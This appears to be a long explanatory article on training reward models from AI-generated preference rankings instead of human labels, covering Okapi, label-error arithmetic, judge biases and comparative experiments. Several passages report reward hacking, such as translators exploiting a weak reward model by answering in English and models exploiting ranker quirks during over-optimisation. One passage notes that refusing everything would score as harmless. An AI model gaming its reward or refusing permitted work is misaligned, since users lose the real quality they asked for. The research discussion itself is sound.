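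Yang and colleagues used these labels to train two reward models, both based on the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs. The other, the Group Relative Reward Model, writes a comparison of the candidates, ranks them and gives each a score consistent with its rank. The two models then supplied the rewards for training a translation model. In the table, "agreement" is the share of pairs ordered the same way, and the last four rows are quality scores out of 100 from another AI judge.

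| Measure | Before training the translator | Bradley–Terry model | Group model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with Gemini on new examples | – | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| Agreement with human ratings, average of five test sets | – | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Expert translation chosen over a model's, difficult texts | – | 58.8% | 73.9% |
| Chinese to English | 85.5 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| English to Chinese | 76.8 | 77.0 | 87.9 |
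| English to Chinese, difficult texts | 74.3 | 66.9 | 84.4 |
| English to seven other languages | 65.7 | 64.9 | 83.9 |

The two reward models reproduce Gemini's rankings about equally well and are about equally close to people's. Because the human ratings include ties, random answers would agree with them only about 39% of the time. The ordinary model is weaker on idioms and slang, and especially when used to train another model. Yang and colleagues found that translation models trained on its scores tended to answer in English when the task required another language.

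This probably happened because Gemini's rankings contained few or no examples of the mistake. A reward model trained on few examples of clumsy Chinese ranked above fluent English is unlikely to learn to score the English lower, and the translator can learn to exploit this by trial and error. Okapi's translation step created a similar risk by hiding the language of each response. Good accuracy on ordinary ranked examples would not reveal the problem.

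It isn't clear how much of the group model's advantage comes from seeing the candidates side by side and how much from writing out its reasoning. Reasoning alone was not enough. A third reward model also reasoned but scored each translation separately, and the translator trained with it fell to 8.2 on the seven other languages. That model's training data also differed, because Gemini had labelled it one translation at a time.

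Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best translation in a poor group still earns a high reward. The group model is also slower than an ordinary reward model because it must write text before giving scores, and it may rank less accurately when a group is much larger than those it trained on.

### Random errors and consistent errors

All of these methods treat the ranker's choices as evidence of quality, but some of those choices are wrong. The effect on the reward model depends on whether the errors are random or consistently favour one kind of response.

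Take random errors first. Suppose the correct scores imply that A beats B with probability p, and each label then flips with probability e, whatever the responses contain. The share of labels that favour A becomes

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so p′ is on the same side of one half as p. The better response still gets most of the labels, and the reward model learns to score it higher. But the score difference it learns, ln(p′ / (1 − p′)), is smaller than the true one. If the true difference is 2, p is 0.881. With e = 0.2, p′ is 0.728 and the learned difference is about 0.99.

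| True difference | Learned with e = 0.1 | Learned with e = 0.2 | Learned with e = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

Large differences shrink the most because the learned difference cannot exceed ln((1 − e) / e), which is 1.39 for e = 0.2. The order is the same in every column.

The labels in a real ranking do not flip independently, but the averages work out the same way. If ChatGPT ranked 60% of sets correctly and the other 40% in random order, each pair in the random sets would be wrong half the time, so e would be 0.2.

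Smaller differences in score also mean that the next stage of training changes the language model less. Rafailov and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. It multiplies that model's probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. Halving every score therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the language model moves in the right direction but not as far.

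More labels can make up for random errors. If a fraction e of the labels is flipped at random, a project needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to be as sure which of two similarly good responses is better as it would be with error-free labels. When e is 0.2, it needs about 2.8 times as many.

Now suppose the ranker likes long answers. It judges as if each response had a score of r + bL, where r is its quality, L its length and b the bonus for length. The probability that it prefers A to B is

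σ((r_A − r_B) + b(L_A − L_B)).

This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with r + bL in place of r. The pairwise loss is therefore lowest when the reward model has learned r + bL, and nothing in the labels separates r from the bonus bL.

Let b be one point per hundred words. A short answer that should lead by 0.7 points will trail by 0.3 if its rival is a hundred words longer, and the ranker will choose the longer answer 57% of the time. The longer answer will then win a majority of 100 such labels about nine times in ten, and a majority of 1,000 practically always. Under random errors with e = 0.2, the better answer would win a majority of 100 labels about 97% of the time, and more labels would raise that chance. Extra labels make the reward model more confident in both cases, but with the length bias it becomes more confident that the worse answer is better.

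The same reasoning explains why shuffling helps against position bias. Suppose the ranker adds 2 points to whichever response comes first. If the better answer leads by 0.7 points, it wins 93.7% of comparisons when it comes first and 21.4% when it comes second. In random order, it wins 57.6% on average, so the reward model learns a difference of 0.30. Shuffling makes the position error random instead of consistent, but it can't do this for a length bonus.

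Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested what happens when errors go in one direction. Models recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers took preference labels that went against the gender stereotype and flipped each with a set probability, so every flip favoured the stereotype. If half of the original labels favoured the stereotype, flipping 40% of the rest would raise that share to 70%, and a reward model would learn to score stereotyped advice about 0.85 higher. Flipping labels in both directions at the same rate would leave the share at half.

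As the researchers flipped more labels, language models trained with standard reward models gave more stereotyped job recommendations. The biased labels were only about jobs, but the reward models learned a general preference for stereotypes from them, so the language models also gave more stereotyped film recommendations.

The effect was much weaker with a different kind of reward model. This kind adds up scores on written criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving harmful help, and learns only how much weight to give each one. One criterion covered treating people differently because of their gender, but none recorded which gender benefited, so the reward model could barely represent the stereotype, no matter how many labels favoured it.

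This design also revealed a bias that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 12B ranked responses under Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for its models, which discourage flattering agreement with the user. Yet the reward model fitted to Gemma's rankings gave such agreement a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen's rankings and negative for those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Gaebler and colleagues could see the bonus and replace it with a penalty because it was a single labeled weight. In a reward model like Okapi's, a similar bonus would be spread across billions of parameters.

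The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on labels kept out of training, but this does not distinguish well between random errors in the labels and a consistent bias. If one label in five is flipped at random, even a reward model that always identifies the better response will match only 80% of them. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose rankings they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers, which is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. By contrast, if ChatGPT consistently favours long answers, a reward model that has learned to do the same will match more of ChatGPT's held-out rankings than one that judges quality alone. Detecting this bias requires labels from a source that doesn't share it, such as people.

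## What is given up when no person ranks

Developers often cite the agreement rate between an AI ranker and people as evidence that the ranker can replace them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figures. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six chatbots to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. On the opening question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

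These figures leave out ties, including every comparison on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. Without ties, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for chatbots of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Okapi's four responses to each instruction seem to come from one model, so the 70% figure is probably the better guide.

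Recent figures vary just as much. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI agents for caregivers, reports that labels based on a language model's scores matched the majority of human votes on 81.3% of 400 pairs. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three recent models each matched individual users on 66% to 67% of pairs. The tasks differ, and the first study compared its labels with a majority vote, which is easier to match than one person's choice.

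Suppose three people and a model each pick the better of two responses 75% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. Any two of the people agree on 62.5% of pairs. The majority of the three is right on 84% of pairs, so the model agrees with the majority on 67%. Comparing these two agreement rates makes the model look more accurate than each person, even though they are equally accurate.

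*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in published studies of AI judges for software. In one study, six people rated how well commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to a change, explained the reason for the change. On the messages that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63 and people's agreement with each other was 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When He, Shan and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

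The table shows the same kind of comparison over all items, including three newer models.

| What people rated | One person against the rest | Best judge in the original study | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content of Java code summaries | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content of Python code summaries | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
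| Commit messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability of code | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Overall, the newer models' ratings are no closer to people's than the older judges' ratings are. However, these figures measure agreement on ratings, so they may understate how well these models rank. A judge that rated every summary one point lower than people did would score worse on agreement but still put the summaries in the same order.

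### Many people's mistakes and one model's

Even if a model and a person agree with other people equally often, their labels are not interchangeable. OpenAI spread its comparisons over about 40 contractors. If one of them disliked numbered lists, that affected roughly a fortieth of the labels, and a colleague who loved lists may have offset some of the effect. ChatGPT made all 1.09 million of Okapi's rankings, so any dislike of lists would affect every set that contained one. More rankings from the same model would not correct this bias, as the arithmetic of consistent errors showed.

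Using several models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled. The task was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the human majority. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges provide about as much information as

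k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, that is 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

Rewording the prompt or making the models' output more random hardly changed the result, and having the models reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. On a set of pairwise preferences, which is closer to what a ranker does, nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones.

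Kohli estimates that the votes of ten people on the same kinds of task are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This estimate is rougher than the figure for models because it treats the people as interchangeable. It also shows that people share some of their mistakes, which hiring more people will not cancel out.

### Length and style

Rankers can share mistakes such as verbosity bias, a preference for longer responses that are no better. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded list before the original, so the answer made every point in the list twice. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

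The result for GPT-3.5 matters most for Okapi, because the ChatGPT model that ranked its responses was probably a GPT-3.5 model. Suppose one Indonesian response explains how salt reaches the sea, and another gives the same explanation twice in different words. ChatGPT might well have ranked the repetitive one higher, and a reward model trained on many such rankings would learn to reward repetition.

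Newer models seem much less prone to favoring longer answers. Norman and colleagues measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges on MT-Bench, about a tenth of the effects reported for 2023 models. They warn that they used only one grading prompt and one measure of length.

Other tests still find a bias toward longer answers in some models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) compared answers with longer versions of themselves. On a measure where zero means no preference, three judges, including a Llama model, favoured the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. When the researchers had cut off the shorter answer, leaving it incomplete, all the judges correctly preferred the longer one at least 88% of the time.

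Before using a ranker, a developer can run the same two tests on it with padded and shortened copies of the project's own responses. If it ranks padded copies higher, comparing only responses of similar length removes most of this bias.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

A model used as a ranker may also show self-preference, which means rating its own answers higher than their quality justifies because it wrote them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and that an early version of Claude gave its own answers one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. The researchers considered the data too limited to prove a bias.

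A model's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer them for being better, and a model may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) addressed this by taking cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and replacing it with an equally poor answer from another model. A judge that is merely confused should choose the replacement as often as it chose its own answer.

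On one set of everyday instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning on average. Only 4.9 percentage points remained after the researchers subtracted the chance it gave other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. Across four earlier experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, the judge's uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

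Recent studies differ on how much LLM judges favour their own responses. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference, so a developer can't remove the effect just by anonymising the responses.

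The preference can extend to other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from those families, though no judge saw its own answers. To hold the quality of the answers constant, they measured whether a family's answers did better with the judge from that family than with the other three judges.

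| Family | Advantage with a judge from the same family |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.4 percentage points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 8.4 points |

A simpler calculation that compared how each judge treated the four families would have given Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. The judges also found text from their own family easier to predict. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, which suggests that much of the effect is a preference for familiar text.

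ChatGPT wrote none of the responses it ranked for Okapi, and the four responses to each instruction seem to come from one model, so ChatGPT could not favour a related model's response over an unrelated model's. But the models that wrote the responses were trained on answers that ChatGPT had translated, so it may have ranked highest the response in each set that sounded most like its own writing.

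A related problem, preference leakage, appears when someone grades the finished model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define it as a judge giving a model inflated scores because the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small ones.

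The preference leakage score measures how far a student model's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both students' teachers, as a percentage of that average. If its own teacher gives it 60% and the other teacher gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, equivalent to win rates of about 62% and 38%. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so the effect depends on the pair of teachers.

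| How GPT-4o and Gemini were involved in training | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Wrote the answers, then judged the students | 23.6% |
| Only chose the better of two answers, then judged the students | 5.2% |
| Wrote the answers; GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same series, judged | 8.9% |
| Wrote the answers; older models from the same companies judged | 2.8% |

The 5.2% is the closest figure for a project that uses AI only to rank, and it is much smaller than the effect of imitating a model's answers. But many projects do both. Okapi's models were trained to imitate an OpenAI model's answers before ChatGPT's rankings were used. Okapi's final evaluation used multiple-choice tests, which avoided the problem of having the same model label and grade. GPT-4 did both in Devine's experiment and in the MT-Bench result for Starling-7B.

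Leakage is hard to spot. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, although a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a different style before judging lowered one score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The simplest remedy is to grade with people, fixed answers or an unrelated model. This protects the evaluation but not the preference labels.

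### Wrong facts, sums and code

A ranker can't penalise a mistake it doesn't detect. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. When GPT-4 worked through the problem before judging, it failed in six trials, often by copying a mistake from the answers. When it first solved the problem without seeing the answers, then used its solution as a reference, it failed in three.

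Okapi's prompt, with no explanation and no reference answer, is closest to the condition with 14 failures.

In *JudgeBench* (2024), whose pairs test knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, GPT-4o scored only 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first, while guessing would give about 50%. Models have improved a lot since then. In Norman and colleagues' tests, agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. The open model Kimi K2.5 reached 0.720 on JudgeBench, which means it was right on about 86% of pairs if the correct response is in each position equally often.

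A model ranking responses in 2026 catches many errors that ChatGPT missed in 2023. It still misses some, particularly small ones like the planted flaws in Ebadian and colleagues' experiment designs. Human labellers would miss many of these flaws too. For maths and code, a project often needs neither a human nor a model to rank responses, because a program can check the final answer or run the code.

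### Whose preferences

When people disagree about a response, often neither side has made a mistake. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people agreed 62.1% of the time on which of two responses was better overall, but 92.3% of the time on specific attributes. The researchers had selected the 23 cases and the attributes, so these rates are not typical. But the gap suggests that people can see the same differences and weigh them differently, as when one reader of the salt answers wants precision and another wants something a child will enjoy.

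Raters often disagree this way. He et al. had six raters score how well commit messages described the change, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. For 45%, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

An AI ranker replaces this range of views with one. Suppose that 60% of the speakers of a language like direct advice and 40% prefer it phrased more deferentially. If many of them label pairs that differ in this way, the direct version wins 60% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher. If an AI ranker always picks the direct version, the reward model keeps widening the gap between the two scores for as long as training allows, and the language model may stop giving deferential advice.

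Okapi had ChatGPT rank responses in 26 languages by the same three criteria, though speakers of different languages, such as Danish and Telugu, may weigh those criteria differently. A model's uncertainty about a ranking is also an unreliable measure of how much people would disagree about it. Kohli cites work by Jiang and colleagues showing that AI judges are poorly calibrated on the items that divide people, and that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

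InstructGPT also merged its contractors' views into a single reward model, so hiring people doesn't automatically solve this. But OpenAI could at least measure how often the contractors disagreed, survey them and hire a different group. Okapi has only one ranking per set of responses, so no one can measure disagreement in its labels.

### Whether the answer helped

A ranker judges a response by how it looks and doesn't use it for a task of its own. Only the person who asked can report whether the explanation made sense to their child or the code worked in their project.

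*DSArena* comes closest to measuring this. Its 779 users submitted their own data and questions, and two AI agents each produced a full analysis in response. The users cast 2,038 votes for the analysis they preferred, without knowing which model had written it. Sun and colleagues showed 500 of these pairs to GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, and each model disagreed with the users about a third of the time.

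Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of cases, compared with 56.7% for the judges. The judges more often preferred the analysis that had used more tools and generated more files. Users were also somewhat more likely to choose the analysis that had finished sooner, which is understandable because they had to wait for it. Rankings of the 12 competing models based on the judges' votes correlated with the ranking based on users' votes at only 0.46 to 0.64.

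Some of these disagreements reflect things only the user knew, such as what the analysis was for. Others may have arisen because the user only glanced at the charts. The two kinds can't be told apart from the votes, because users voted after looking at the reports, not after acting on them.

Most human preference labels don't contain this kind of evidence either. OpenAI's contractors judged answers to other people's questions and had to infer what the user wanted, much as ChatGPT does. A project therefore loses less of this evidence when it replaces contractors with an AI ranker than when it replaces votes from its own users.

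### Can a model outgrow its ranker?

A reward model trained on ChatGPT's rankings learns to score responses the way ChatGPT ranks them. If ChatGPT can't distinguish a good proof from a bad one, its rankings contain no information about the difference, and more training on them can't add it. On this argument, ChatGPT's ability to judge responses limits how good the trained model can become.

The usual reply is that judging is easier than writing. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time. If it makes four attempts, at least one will be correct 87% of the time. If the same model could always recognise a correct answer, it would rank one first in 87% of sets, and training on those rankings could raise its accuracy well above 40%. The limit is then the best answer the ranker can recognise, which may be better than the answers it usually writes.

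The extent of this depends on how much easier judging is than answering, and the evidence is mixed. In Zheng and colleagues' maths test, judging was harder, since GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. Roytburg and colleagues note that in many studies the models that do better at a task also judge it better, so a model tends to be a poor judge of questions it can't answer. In that case, the 87% falls towards 40% on the questions where improvement matters most.

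Kohli cites a related proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt about evaluation rather than training. When the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labels from people still needs at least 500 with the judge's help.

ChatGPT's limits as a ranker probably had little effect on Okapi, whose models were much weaker and could learn plenty even from imperfect rankings. A ranker's limits matter more to a company training its strongest model, because no better ranker is available. People have limits as rankers too, since they can't reliably rank answers in fields they don't understand.

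### Flaws in human labels

People's labels need the same scrutiny. Awuni and colleagues recruited three graduate-level researchers to label 400 pairs, with ties allowed and the models' names hidden, and had to exclude one under quality rules set in advance. The other two, both specialists in language technology, gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of pairs.

Some human labels are also weak evidence of what people prefer, because labellers are willing to change them after reading an explanation. When a labeller in Zheng and colleagues' study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the labeller GPT-4's explanation. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. They may have noticed something they missed the first time, or they may have given up a sound decision because the explanation was fluent.

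A confident tone also sways people. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had people mark errors in responses that varied in assertiveness. The people noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive responses, and they gave factual accuracy too little weight in their overall preference scores.

Attractive presentation may have a similar effect. *DSArena* reports 37 pairs in which the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of these pairs, while the three judges chose it in 68% to 78%. In one pair, a user preferred the report with stronger charts, while two of the judges explained that the other handled incomplete survival data properly and did not treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference.

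The AI judges themselves decided which report was more correct, so it is to be expected that they tended to choose that report. Without an independent expert's verdict, the 37 pairs show that users and models have different priorities, but not how often the users were wrong.

Human preferences are also difficult for a reward model to learn. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic. None reached 0.74 on a measure of how well their scores separated preferred responses from rejected ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple measurements, including length and whether the response was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. Oprea and Bâra point out that each label combines several criteria into one choice and that annotators apply those criteria differently. An AI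 ranker's labels could well be easier to predict, but perhaps only because it applies one set of habits more consistently.

Human labels can contain information that AI rankers lack. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers and tested eight language models as judges. Their majority vote matched the human preferences less well than an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels.

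## What models trained on AI rankings gained

Flawed labels can still improve a model trained on them. In Okapi's experiments, models trained with ChatGPT's rankings scored about two percentage points higher on two of three benchmarks than models trained only to imitate example answers. But the two kinds of model also used the data differently, so the rankings may not have caused the improvement. Experiments in English that change only the source of the labels provide clearer evidence. Later work in other languages also makes it doubtful that Okapi needed separate rankings for each of its 26 languages.

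### Okapi's scores

For each language, the team trained two models from the same base model. One was trained to imitate the answers to all 158,000 translated instructions. The other was trained to imitate only the 52,000 answers from Alpaca, then trained with reinforcement learning on 64,000 of the newer instructions. A reward model provided the rewards, and it was trained on ChatGPT's rankings of responses to the remaining 42,000 instructions.

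The team tested both on ARC (1,170 school science questions), HellaSwag (9,162 questions about what is likely to happen next in an everyday situation) and MMLU (13,062 questions on academic and professional subjects). All three are multiple choice, and random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows *Okapi*'s reported averages across 26 languages for BLOOM and 14 for LLaMA.

| Base model and benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning | Difference between the last two |
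| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM, ARC | 28.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| BLOOM, HellaSwag | 36.8 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 1.8 |
| BLOOM, MMLU | 27.1 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 0.3 |
| LLaMA, ARC | 33.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 | 2.1 |
| LLaMA, HellaSwag | 46.4 | 47.1 | 49.6 | 2.5 |
| LLaMA, MMLU | 29.8 | 30.1 | 30.8 | 0.7 |

With 1,170 questions, an ARC score of 30% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a 1.6-point difference in a single language could easily be chance. But with BLOOM, the model with reinforcement learning did better in all 26 languages on both ARC and HellaSwag. With LLaMA, the only exception was Catalan on HellaSwag. The languages share the same translated questions, so the results are not independent, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck.

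The results were different on MMLU, where reinforcement learning with BLOOM came out ahead in 16 languages, behind in eight and level in two. BLOOM's average was slightly higher before any fine-tuning. The Okapi paper suggests that its instructions, like Alpaca's, mostly exercise general knowledge and simple reasoning, which help more with ARC and HellaSwag than with the professional subjects in MMLU.

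The seven languages with the least training text gained least.

| Languages (BLOOM) | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 high-resource | 32.3 → 34.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 26.9 → 27.5 |
| 11 medium-resource | 28.0 → 29.8 | 36.9 → 38.9 | 26.7 → 27.1 |
| 7 low-resource | 24.7 → 25.6 | 31.2 → 32.3 | 26.1 → 26.1 |

These scores can't show whether ChatGPT translated and ranked Kannada or Telugu responses badly. On ARC in Kannada, BLOOM scored 24.7% before fine-tuning, 24.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 24.6% with reinforcement learning. A model that can't answer the questions will score about 25% by guessing, however good its preference labels were. HellaSwag is a little more informative because the scores are above the guessing rate, and the low-resource languages gained about half as much on it as the others. The team did not use LLaMA for any of the seven low-resource languages,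 so there are no LLaMA results to compare.

### What Okapi's comparison leaves out

*Okapi* compares its final model, which imitated 52,000 answers before reinforcement learning, with a different model that imitated three times as many. If the extra imitation did harm, the final model could already have been ahead when reinforcement learning began. The most useful missing number is its score at that point.

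This is a realistic possibility. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, one fine-tuned on 10,000 Alpaca examples and the other on 52,000. Human judges preferred the first model's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 44.3% of the time, and the second model's 40.7% of the time. More imitation did not help there, and may have hurt slightly. Okapi's reinforcement learning was also fairly light, adjusting only the top four layers of each model, whereas supervised fine-tuning adjusted all of them.

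Even if reinforcement learning caused the whole gain, ChatGPT's judgment might not account for all of it. To measure the value of the rankings, the researchers could have trained another reward model on the same responses in random order. Ranking the untranslated responses would have tested the effect of translating them into English first, and human rankings would have shown how much ChatGPT's mistakes reduced the gain. Each comparison would have needed only one or two languages, but *Okapi* includes none of them.

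The benchmarks also measure something different from what ChatGPT ranked. ChatGPT compared written answers for correctness, coherence and naturalness. On the benchmarks, the testing software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. A model could therefore learn to write much better explanations in Indonesian without scoring higher.

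ChatGPT also translated the benchmarks, using the same prompt as for the instructions. A model trained on ChatGPT's Hindi may do better on ChatGPT's Hindi questions than on ones a Hindi speaker would write. This could inflate the gain over the base models, but it doesn't explain the advantage of reinforcement learning, since the models with only supervised fine-tuning had imitated more of ChatGPT's translations. Bad translations would instead shrink the differences between models, because every model has to guess when a mistranslated question no longer has a right answer.

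*Okapi* also points out that its models outscore BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned on more than 78 million multilingual instructions. But BLOOMZ is an easy model to beat, since BLOOM with no fine-tuning also outscores it on all three averages.

### Human and AI labels on the same task

*AlpacaFarm* includes the kind of comparison Okapi lacks. Dubois and colleagues, at Stanford, started from the LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples and had it write pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. They then collected labels for the pairs from three sources:

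- 16 crowdworkers who had passed a screening test
- GPT-4 with a single prompt
- a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made from several OpenAI models and prompts, with 25% of the labels flipped at random

The pool was meant to imitate people's inconsistency, so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. Across 11 models and methods, the ranking in simulation almost exactly matched the ranking with human labels and human judges (rank correlation 0.98).

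Human judgments of the models trained on each kind of label are more useful for this question. The table shows how often each model's answer beat one from text-davinci-003.

| Model | Win rate with human judges |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 55% |
| Human labels, best of 16 responses | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning with GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44% |
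| Reinforcement learning with the noisy simulated labels | 43% |

In the second row, the language model itself did not change. It wrote 16 responses, and the reward model picked the one to return.

GPT-4's labels produced a gain of about six points, roughly half of the 11 points that human labels produced. The noisy simulated labels produced no gain. The difference between the human and GPT-4 gains is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, though there was only one model for each kind of label. The human labels may also have had an advantage because the same pool of crowdworkers seems to have provided both the labels and the final verdicts, and a model trained on one group's preferences should do especially well when that group judges it. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT likewise predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on slightly better than those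 of other people.

Part of the gain in all these models may come from longer answers, which both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 278 characters. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average to 570, and reinforcement learning lengthened them further.

Dubois and colleagues also looked for over-optimisation, which happens when a language model's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. With both human labels and noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose and then fell as training continued. With GPT-4's labels, it did not fall. GPT-4 was much more consistent with itself than the people were with each other, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, leaving more errors for the language model to exploit.

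That experiment doesn't establish that labels from a single AI ranker are safe to optimise against, because GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results. If the model had learned to exploit a quirk in GPT-4's rankings, GPT-4 would have scored that as an improvement. People judged only one stage of the GPT-4-trained model, so the experiment can't show whether they would have seen its answers get worse with further training. Okapi also used one ranker throughout, and it could have had the same problem without it showing up in the benchmark results.

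In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) found a smaller difference between training on human labels and training on AI labels. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, relabel existing sets of human comparisons. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and asked people to compare the two models' responses.

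| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on AI labels, against supervised fine-tuning only | 71% | 63% |
| Trained on human labels, against supervised fine-tuning only | 73% | 64% |
| Trained on AI labels, against trained on human labels | 50% | 52% |

The differences between human and AI labels were not statistically significant. Both methods made the answers longer, but both still beat supervised fine-tuning after the researchers corrected for length. On a fourth dataset, from Stanford, neither method produced a meaningful improvement after that correction.

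In dialogue designed to provoke harmful answers, people rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained with AI labels, 76% from the one trained with human labels and 64% from the model before reinforcement learning. Training with AI labels clearly produced more harmless responses, but it may not have made the assistant better overall. The raters judged only harmlessness, so an assistant that refused every request would have done very well.

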